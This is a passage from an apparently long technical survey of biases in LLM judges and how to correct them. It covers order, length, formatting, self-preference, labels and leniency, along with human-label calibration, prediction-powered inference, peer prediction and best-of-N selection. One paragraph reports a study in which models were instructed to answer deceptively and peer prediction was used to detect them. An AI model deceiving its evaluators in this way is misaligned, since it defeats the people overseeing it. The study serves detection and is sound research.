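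Letting the judge call two answers equal, with no other change, made the verdicts less consistent in six of the eight combinations. Judges often said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. The option worked better when the judge assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. Adding both the analysis and the "equal" option to separate judgments of each criterion reduced inconsistency by 44–65%.

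This correction uses extra tokens and leaves fewer clear verdicts. The judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, compared with 37–73% with the analysis but no "equal" option. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the summaries the judges called equal really were.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can also affect the judge's choice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) corrects for this by rotating the list until each score has appeared equally often in each position, then averaging the results. On a five-point scale, this takes ten calls per answer.

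### Length

A judge may prefer a long answer because it contains more, or just because it is long. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates these two causes with two sets of answer pairs. The first set has 50 pairs, in which one answer says much the same as the other in more words. The second has 25 pairs, in which one answer is complete and the other is the same text cut to about 40% of its length.

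The table's middle column shows the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score about zero.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

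All five judges recognised a complete answer, but three also rewarded padding. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers, although its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. A standard length penalty could make some judges' scores worse, so evaluators need to test the judge they plan to use.

Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges, among others, and found almost no link between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011. They conclude that length bias has become small, at least for the single prompt they used. Soumik's test isolates the effect of length better, because ordinary answers differ in many other ways, and a preference for long answers could go unnoticed if the long ones happened to be worse in other respects.

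Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge named a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. They then set a target of 10% of the article's length and had the model rewrite each summary until a program's word count was within 10% of that target. After this, the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

Some of that fall may not be bias, because another 14 words can hold another fact. The correction also takes many attempts for some models. The best model's first drafts met the target 60% of the time and the worst model's 7%, and the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per summary.

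### Length-controlled win rates

Instead of changing the answers, an evaluator can adjust the win rate afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the best-known method, for AlpacaEval's comparisons with a fixed baseline. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from three things:

log-odds of winning = strength of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the instruction.

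The evaluator then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted chances of winning over all instructions. Suppose a model has a strength of 0.1, the extra length of its answers adds 0.5, and the instruction has no effect. Its ordinary win rate is 65%, and its length-controlled win rate is 52%. The adjustment requires no extra judge calls. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

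The main objection to controlling for length is that some of the length may be useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds that longer answers tend to carry more information, and proposes comparing answers of similar length. If a legal memo is longer because it discusses two more relevant cases, the length is part of the improvement. A length-controlled win rate estimates how the memo would do if it were no longer than its rival, so it can undervalue the memo the client actually receives.

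The regression can also fail when one model's answers are nearly always longer, because the data then contain few or no short answers from that model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this concern about a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. A comparison of budgets has the same weakness if a larger budget lengthens almost every answer.

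Length control does not remove every effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. Evaluators should report the ordinary win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together. If a larger budget wins on the ordinary rate but not the length-controlled one, someone has to read a sample of answers and decide whether the extra text is worth having.

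### Formatting and confident tone

To test for formatting bias, Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold text. The share of verdicts for the formatted version exceeded the share for plain prose by 0.76 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 with Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 with GPT-4o. When given two identical answers, the judges showed almost no preference for either position.

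Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't always a mistake. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. This suggests that the judges overvalue formatting, but the check was very small, one of the two people was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

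The preference for formatted answers was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where structure is most likely to help, and weakest for creative writing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator can also remove formatting from all answers before judging them, which is easy but hides any real gain in readability.

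Evaluators can also test a judge for tone bias by rewriting answers. In Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting test, described earlier, tone and wordiness swayed paired verdicts far more than single scores. Evaluators can therefore check paired results by scoring each answer separately. If answers from a larger budget win in pairs but don't score higher separately, the difference may be too small to show up in single scores, or the judge may be responding to style.

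### The judge's own text

Suppose a judge compares answers from its own model with a rival's, and prefers its own 75% of the time. This looks like favouritism, but its answers may simply be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two possibilities as follows. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better, g the share of those that it gives to itself, and h the share of the other pairs that it gives to itself. Its own answers then win more often than they should by

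(1 − a) × h − a × (1 − g).

Suppose a judge's own answer is better than a rival's in 70% of cases (a = 0.7). The judge chooses its own answer in 90% of those cases (g = 0.9) and in 40% of the cases where the rival's is better (h = 0.4). Overall, it chooses its own answer 75% of the time, 5 percentage points more often than that answer is better. The excess is small because the judge's errors partly cancel out, since it wrongly chooses its own answer in 12% of all cases and wrongly chooses the rival's in 7%.

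Even that 40% may reflect an inability to recognise a good answer rather than favouritism, since these are often questions that the judge's model answered badly. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge prefers this substitute to the rival's answer 36% of the time, its preference for its own text accounts for only 4 of the 40 percentage points.

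With this control, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained in data from four earlier studies, which covered 37,448 comparisons. Around half of the results were no longer statistically significant, but some large effects persisted. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. The judge models in these experiments are now old.

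Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers often rely on other models to judge which answer is worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the judge's score for its own answers minus the score a panel of strong models gives those answers. Subtracting the panel's score controls for quality only to the extent that the panel judges quality correctly. It also misses any preference that the judge and the panel share.

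Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, test for self-preference with a method that doesn't require knowing which answer is better. They had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 images, and then had each model score all the captions. They rescaled each judge's average scores to remove differences in severity, and then the average scores each model's captions received to remove differences in quality. All 12 judges still rated their own captions higher than the other judges' ratings would predict.

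Some models also favoured output from closely related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions from other LLaVA models. After rescaling, the results show how unusual a judge's rating is, but not how many points of favouritism it contains. A weighted panel of judges reduced the bias without reducing agreement with people, but it requires a call to every judge. Panel members should come from different developers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge scores its own answers, and treats preference for the judge's model family as a remaining concern.

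Another way to test for self-preference is to remove differences in wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then rate their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

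Both results could hold if judges favour familiar wording, since models write captions in their own words but make selections from a shared list. Koyama and colleagues suggest that a judge may score text like its own higher because it assigns that text a high probability. Chae and colleagues doubt this explanation because each model's selections also followed a recognisable pattern. Either way, self-preference should matter less for choosing a budget than for choosing a model, because the same model usually writes the answers at every budget. It could still distort a comparison if the larger budget adds a second model to revise the answers.

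### Labels and undisclosed cues

Chae and colleagues found no clear effect of authorship in a blind test, but judges gave higher scores to selections they were told were their own. The researchers repeated the test on selections that each judge had rated about equally, labelling some "your own selection" and attributing others to "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those attributed to another model, regardless of who had made them. In a repeat with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the difference in overall score was smaller, at 0.2 points.

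Removing authorship labels before judging corrects this bias and takes almost no effort. This matters for systems that use their budget on revision, because when a model drafts an answer and then scores it, the conversation may show that the draft is its own. The system can instead start a new conversation and present the draft without an authorship label.

Reading the judge's explanation is a poor way to detect these effects. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. It then swapped the labels without moving the answers, and measured how much more often the judge chose the first answer when it had the favoured label. It also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label.

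| Judge and label | Task | Change in verdicts | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, date | Creative writing | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, human or AI author | Creative writing | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, author's education | Creative writing | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

A label could change most verdicts without appearing in the judge's explanations, or appear in nearly half the explanations with almost no effect on the verdicts. The table shows some of the most extreme results, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were steadier. Labels giving the author's gender had little effect on any judge. All six judges are old, and real answers rarely come with such blunt labels, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice. But they are good evidence that an evaluator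 should test for a cue by swapping it, even if the judge's explanations never mention it.

### Lenient judges

Some judges give high scores to almost everything. In the blind test of story selections, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of about 6 out of 7. On every criterion, it and Llama 4 Maverick each placed at least 81% of their scores on two neighbouring values.

Leniency does not affect comparisons if it adds the same amount to every score, but it can hide differences between answers near the top of the scale. If a judge adds two points on a scale that ends at 10, answers that deserve 7 and 8 get 9 and 10, which preserves the difference, but answers that deserve 8 and 9 both get 10. A larger test-time budget could then improve the answers without raising their scores.

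An evaluator can test a judge for leniency by giving it an answer that should fail. Lee, Park and Im (2026) did this in *MM-JudgeBias* with 26 judges that score answers to questions about images. They replaced both the question and the image with blanks and measured how far the score fell towards the minimum of 1. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell 99% of the way to the minimum, but GPT-5.1's fell only 20%. At that rate, an answer that first scored 9 out of 10 would still get 7.4 when the judge had no question or image to check it against.

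Removing only the question lowered even Gemini 3 Pro's scores by just 28%, perhaps because the image and the answer often reveal the question. Evaluators of text can run a similar test by pairing a fluent answer with the wrong question. They should also look at the distribution of scores before running a large study.

A stricter description of the top score can spread scores out. Comparing answers in pairs avoids the ceiling on scores, since the judge can prefer one of two answers that it would both score 10. A statistical model of the kind in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* can adjust for the severity of different judges using far less compute than another round of judge calls. But it cannot recover a difference between two answers if every judge gave both the top score.

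### How well the corrections work

In the same April 2026 study, Soumik compared nine ways to reduce bias, using 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers that people had already judged. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict, which could be a tie. In the combined method, the judge reasons step by step, scores the answers on five criteria, and compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie.

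| Judge | Simple prompt | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined method helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash most, and both gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It made little difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude cost about $0.015.

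On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, judging each pair in both orders lowered agreement for all five judges, with GPT-4o's falling from 73% to 62%. The method records a tie whenever the verdict flips with the order. Ties suit MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs ties, but they are always wrong on LLMBar. Giving each flip half a point, as in the win rate above, would have avoided this penalty. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on LLMBar and raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

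Better agreement with people did not always mean less bias. The combined method changed Claude's slight preference for concise answers into a preference for longer ones, from −0.12 to +0.14, and moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.28. It also slightly increased Claude's preference for formatting. An evaluator who changes the judge's prompt to fix one bias therefore has to repeat the tests for the others. With human verdicts on a sample of answers, the evaluator can estimate the remaining error and correct for it statistically.

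| Bias | Test | Correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap the two answers | Judge both orders and count flips as ties | Win rates pulled towards 50% |
| Length | Pad an answer, or cut one short | Match lengths or use a length-controlled win rate | Doubt about whether the extra text was useful |
| Formatting and tone | Restyle an answer without changing its content | Remove formatting; check with single scores | Loss of real gains in readability |
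| Own or related text | Substitute another model's equally weak answer | Use a panel of judges from different developers | Preferences that the whole panel shares |
| Labels | Swap the labels | Remove them | Clues to authorship in the text |
| Leniency | Score an answer to the wrong question | Use stricter descriptions or paired comparisons | Differences lost at the top of the scale |

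## Checking a judge against people and correcting its results

An evaluator can test a judge only for biases that someone has thought of. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers measures its total error, whatever the cause. The evaluator can then use that error to correct the judge's results on the other answers.

### Building a human-labelled sample

The labelled answers should resemble the ones the judge will score. To compare budgets, an evaluator can draw prompts at random, collect the answer generated for each prompt at every budget, and have people rate all the answers by the stated standard. For the employment memo, a lawyer would decide whether each version could go to the client unchanged.

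Leaving out pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart can overstate how often a judge agrees with experts, because neighbouring budgets produce many such pairs. They are often left out because raters find them slow and disagree about them. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. A sample of only clear pairs would put its agreement at 95%, but in a comparison where seven pairs in ten are close, its agreement would be about 70%.

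Single scores have the same problem. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but the scores distinguished only three levels of human-judged quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Such scores can separate bad answers from good ones but can't show whether a larger budget has turned a 7 into an 8.

Human ratings, like judge calls, are usually more useful on new answers than on answers already rated. But when each answer has only one rater, that rater's mistakes make the judge look worse than it is. If a rater is wrong about 10% of answers, even a perfect judge agrees with that rater only 90% of the time. If three such raters vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, so a perfect judge agrees with it 97% of the time. A sensible compromise is to use three raters on part of the sample, which shows how consistent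 they are, and one on the rest.

Raters should see the answers in random order, without knowing which budget produced them or how the judge scored them. This does not protect against biases that people share with the judge. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which adding meaningless text to a review also raised people's ratings of it. Raters therefore need enough time to check the content of a long answer.

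*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, notes that a different group of raters would also give somewhat different results, and that testing newer models becomes harder as researchers lose access to the original experts. If an evaluator might consider a higher budget later, it is safer to have the same experts label some of that budget's answers now.

### Three measures of agreement

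Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But raw agreement depends on how many answers are good, so a useless judge can score highly on it.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance, given how often the judge and the people each pass an answer:

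kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The table compares a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones with a judge that passes everything.

| Judge | Share of answers that are good | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good, fails 70% of bad | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Passes 90% of good, fails 70% of bad | 90% | 88% | 0.47 |
| Passes everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
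| Passes everything | 90% | 90% | 0 |

When 90% of the answers are good, the judge that passes everything has higher raw agreement with people than the useful judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about judges that pass everything. Kappa is zero for such a judge, but it also drops from 0.60 to 0.47 for the useful judge as the answers improve. A larger test-time budget that improves the answers could therefore lower kappa even if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

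Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. When half the answers are good, a judge that passes 70% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.60, the same as the first judge in the table. But it would pass 40% of all the answers, while the first judge would pass 60%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of answers, its reported pass rate can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, two systems' true pass rates would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee the right ranking. This is the worst case, in which every error on the weaker system raises its pass rate and every error on the better system lowers it.

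Milder versions do occur. In one of their tests, Llama 3 70B answered multiple-choice questions with 79% accuracy, and its answers served as the key for grading ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly out of order. This method marks a better model wrong whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong. Something similar could happen if a model with a larger budget finds a legal point outside the judge's knowledge.

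Rank correlation measures whether the judge and people put answers in the same order, which makes it useful for grades. But if the judge gives every answer from the larger budget an extra point, the rank correlation within each budget stays the same while the comparison between budgets is wrong.

A judge's scores may also correlate well with people's on one kind of text but not on another. Xu and colleagues compared automatic scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. GPT-4o as a judge had the highest correlation, at 0.54. On reviews of conference papers, however, adding fixed, meaningless sentences raised its scores. It also scored reviews that a model wrote from only the abstract about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the human reviews they replaced. GPT-4o is an old judge, but a newer one could have the same problem if an evaluator checks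 it only on answers produced with a small budget and then uses it on longer ones.

### Correcting a pass rate

For a yes-or-no judge, two error rates are more useful than any single measure of agreement. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate then combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

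Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. Consider 1,000 memos, half of them good, and a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The judge passes 450 good memos and 150 bad ones, for a pass rate of 60%. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, which is the true rate.

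Now suppose the judge passes 63% of the memos from a larger budget. If its error rates are unchanged, the true rate is 55%, and the real improvement of five points is larger than the rise in the judge's pass rate. But the larger budget may produce longer memos that the judge wrongly passes more often. If its specificity has dropped to 0.64, the true rate is still 50%.

| Budget | Judge's pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | True pass rate |
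|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Large, same error rates | 63% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 55% |
| Large, judge fooled more often | 63% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 50% |

The judge's pass rate is the same in the last two rows, so an evaluator can tell which is true only from human labels on answers from the larger budget. The evaluator therefore has to check the judge at each budget. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled answers, and they say that length and style may affect its verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction with separate error rates for different kinds of output, such as short and long answers. Separating answers by length helps if only length changes with the budget, but a larger budget may also change the tone or the kind of mistakes.

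Error rates also depend on the judge's prompt. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges give their verdict before their critique instead of after it. The judges then correctly identified more of the rubric criteria that an answer met, but fewer of those it failed. The reference labels came from three stronger models rather than people. Still, an evaluator who changes the judge or its prompt should measure the error rates again. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this requires no new human labels, because the new judge can score stored answers that people have already labelled.

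The correction is only as precise as the measured error rates. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled memos, the 95% confidence interval around the true rate of 50% runs from about 41% to 59%, however many other memos the judge scores. Having people label 200 random memos and ignoring the judge would give a narrower interval, from 43% to 57%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it. Newer judges may meet it more often, but evaluators have to measure this for their own task.

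### Combining a few human labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, makes better use of the same labels. People score a small random sample of answers, and the judge scores both this sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled sample.

For example, the judge passes 63% of 5,000 memos from the large budget. Experts label another 200 and pass 100 of them, while the judge passes 126 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is therefore 13 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 63 − 13 = 50%. At the small budget, the judge passes 120 of the 200 labelled memos and the experts again pass 100, so the estimate is 60 − 10 = 50%. If the evaluator had used the small budget's correction for both, the large budget would have appeared three points better.

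The method also works for average grades, as long as the judge and the people use the same scale. A refined version gives the judge a weight, λ:

human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled sample).

The estimate starts from the average human score and adjusts it if the judge scored the labelled answers unusually high or low. The best weight for this adjustment, λ, is smaller when the judge's scores track people's less closely. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone.

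The table gives the margin of error at the small budget for each method, with 200 human labels and unlimited judge scores.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±5.5 points |

The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, without using the share of labelled answers that are good. It still works if that share is different among the new answers, while Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased. When choosing a budget, an evaluator can usually avoid this bias by labelling a random sample at each budget, so prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

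Even ±5.5 points is too imprecise to detect a five-point improvement. If each budget is tested on a separate sample and the judge is equally accurate at both, estimating the difference to within five points takes about 480 labels per budget, compared with about 770 without the judge. Using the same prompts at both budgets usually reduces these numbers, because some prompts are hard at any budget. Experts can also compare the two answers to each prompt directly, and the same method then corrects the judge's estimate of the win rate.

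### How much labelling a judge can save

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores and random sampling, no unbiased method can make human labels go further than by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²).

For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.375 at the small budget and the factor is 1.6, so 200 labels with the judge are as informative as 320 without it.

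Their main result concerns a judge that is no better than the model it grades, meaning that it agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so it can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it scores. If a model's memos are good 85% of the time and the judge agrees with lawyers 85% of the time, an evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 labels still needs at least 500.

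Actual savings are often smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the savings factor stayed below two for every model. On multiple-choice questions with yes-or-no scores, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised it, but it remained below two when the graded model was stronger than the judge.

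High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of a model's answers are good and a judge fails one answer in ten at random, it agrees with people 82% of the time, and its 90% pass rate matches the true rate. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, so ρ is zero and the evaluator needs as many human labels as without the judge.

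The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Checking that a memo cites the right statute may be easy enough, but judging whether its legal strategy is sound may not be. Choosing which answers to label instead of drawing them at random can also help somewhat.

The limit is more likely to apply as the test-time budget grows, because the answers improve while the judge stays the same. Human labels may therefore be hardest to replace at large budgets, where an evaluator most needs to know whether adding more computation is worthwhile. Using more computation for the judge could offset this if it makes the judge more accurate.

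### When more than one rating is reasonable

Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need this assumption. To estimate the average share of lawyers who would approve a memo, for example, an evaluator can send each memo to a randomly chosen lawyer. Disagreement among the lawyers increases the number of labels needed but does not bias the estimate.

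Checking a judge is harder when a single rater considers more than one verdict reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of forcing such raters to pick one. Suppose 60% of lawyers think a memo should pass, 10% think it should fail, and 30% think either verdict is reasonable. If the last group fails the memo when forced to choose, the memo's pass rate is 60%. A judge with the same 60/10/30 split that resolves the 30% as passes would give it a pass rate of 90%. The judge would look inaccurate even though it differs from the lawyers only in how it resolves that 30%. Another judge could match the 60% pass rate with quite a different split.

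Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal raters' underlying views. They recommend adding an option for doubtful cases, such as "maybe" or "tie", with clear instructions on when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and the evaluator can compare how often people and the judge mark each verdict. For data that already contain forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 items worked almost as well.

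Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new method. The researchers did not know which verdicts the human raters would have considered reasonable, so they simulated a range of possibilities. The size of the loss with real raters is therefore uncertain.

Forcing raters to choose pass or fail can also distort a comparison between budgets. If a larger budget turns memos that lawyers would reject into memos that could reasonably pass or fail, the measured improvement may be large or zero, depending on how raters settle doubtful cases. A "maybe" option would show the change directly.

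### Scoring without human labels

Peer prediction tries to score answers without labels. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original 2005 version, in which a person's score depends on how well their report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. The idea is that people who have examined the same thing carefully will have useful information about each other's reports.

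Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt this to language models. A small model estimates the probability of one system's answer, first without help and then after reading a second system's answer. The second system scores

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the probability of the first from 1% to 4%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The procedure repeats this for every pair of systems and averages the results.

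The researchers told some models to answer deceptively and tested whether they could identify those models from their scores. Judge models did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the scorer's size. The questions had known answers, which the researchers withheld from the scorer, so the results may not fully apply to essays or advice. Peer prediction also took 20–80 GPU hours on 37,000 questions, compared with 10–30 for a judge.

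Xu and colleagues use the same kind of score for reviews of research papers, after rewriting the reviews to remove differences in style. Their best version correlated at 0.48 with the instructor's grades, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.54. Unlike GPT-4o's scores, its scores did not rise when they added meaningless sentences, and the scores fell when a review used only the abstract.

These methods replace human labels with assumptions about the answers:

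- The systems must answer independently. The guarantee in Qiu and colleagues' paper does not cover systems that coordinate their answers.
- The systems and the scoring model must share the same prior beliefs, or else come from a large and varied pool.
- The scoring model's probabilities must be reasonably accurate.
- Xu and colleagues' method needs some original human content among the answers it compares. If every reference review came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o could get the highest score simply for resembling itself.

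Other versions work only with simple verdicts and calculate scores from the pattern of agreement across many tasks. According to *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), the tasks have to be similar. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that no useful unbiased score of this kind exists with three or fewer pairs of reports.

Even when the assumptions hold, an answer gets credit only for information that helps predict other answers. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) notes that two answers can share no more information than either one contains about the task. A memo could therefore earn no credit for a sound argument that no other memo mentions.

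The independence assumption is especially doubtful when comparing budgets for a single model, because its answers at different budgets tend to share the same mistakes. If a larger budget makes the answers more alike, their peer scores could rise without the answers getting better. Like win rates, peer scores cannot measure what an improvement is worth. Peer prediction may still help check whether a judge is rewarding padding, but it cannot replace a human-labelled sample at each budget.

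## Choosing among many samples with an imperfect scorer

A system that samples many answers usually has to return one. For an open-ended task, it often chooses with a judge model or reward model, called the selector. The selector's errors change which answer the user receives. An evaluator measuring the quality of the returned answers then uses a scorer again, called the grader, whose errors distort that measurement.

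The scores used to select an answer can't also be used to measure its quality. Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest proxy score, so it favours overrated answers as well as good ones. If the scores were random, best-of-N would return a random answer, but the winning score would still rise with N.

### Producing a good answer and recognising it

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is good, but the system still has to find it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed a released log of a small Llama model's attempts at 500 competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems but was the most common answer for only 45%. They call the difference between these two rates the identifiability gap.

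For open-ended tasks, the corresponding quantity is headroom, the gap in true quality between an average sample and the best sample in the pool. Adding samples can raise the quality of the best one but cannot lower it, so expected headroom grows with N as long as the answers vary in quality. How much of this improvement the user gets depends on the selector.

To measure how much a better selector could improve results, an evaluator can have experts grade every sample for a few prompts, then compare the average sample, the one the selector picked, and the best one. If the best sample is hardly better than the average, a better selector won't help much. If it is much better than the one the selector picked, the selector is missing good samples. The experts should grade the best sample a second time, because the highest of, say, 64 noisy grades is probably too high by chance.

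### The normal model of selection

Suppose that, for a given prompt, true quality and the selector's score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, an answer with score s has an expected quality of ρ × s. Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain in true quality over a single sample is then

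gain = ρ × m(N).

A perfect selector has ρ = 1, so m(N) is the ceiling.

| Samples | Ceiling, m(N) | Gain at ρ = 0.6 | Gain at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 0.85 |

The selector captures the same share of the headroom, ρ, for any number of samples N. Doubling ρ doubles the gain, while each successive quadrupling of N adds less than the one before. A selector with ρ = 0.3 needs about 2,000 samples to match a perfect selector with four.

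We can also use the model to decide how to divide a fixed number of judge calls. Suppose the noisy judge from the earlier example, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, gives each answer a score that averages to its true quality over many calls. With 16 calls, scoring 16 answers once each gives a gain of 0.79, scoring eight answers twice each gives 0.82, and scoring four answers four times each gives 0.73. Eight answers are slightly better than 16 here and take half as much compute to generate.

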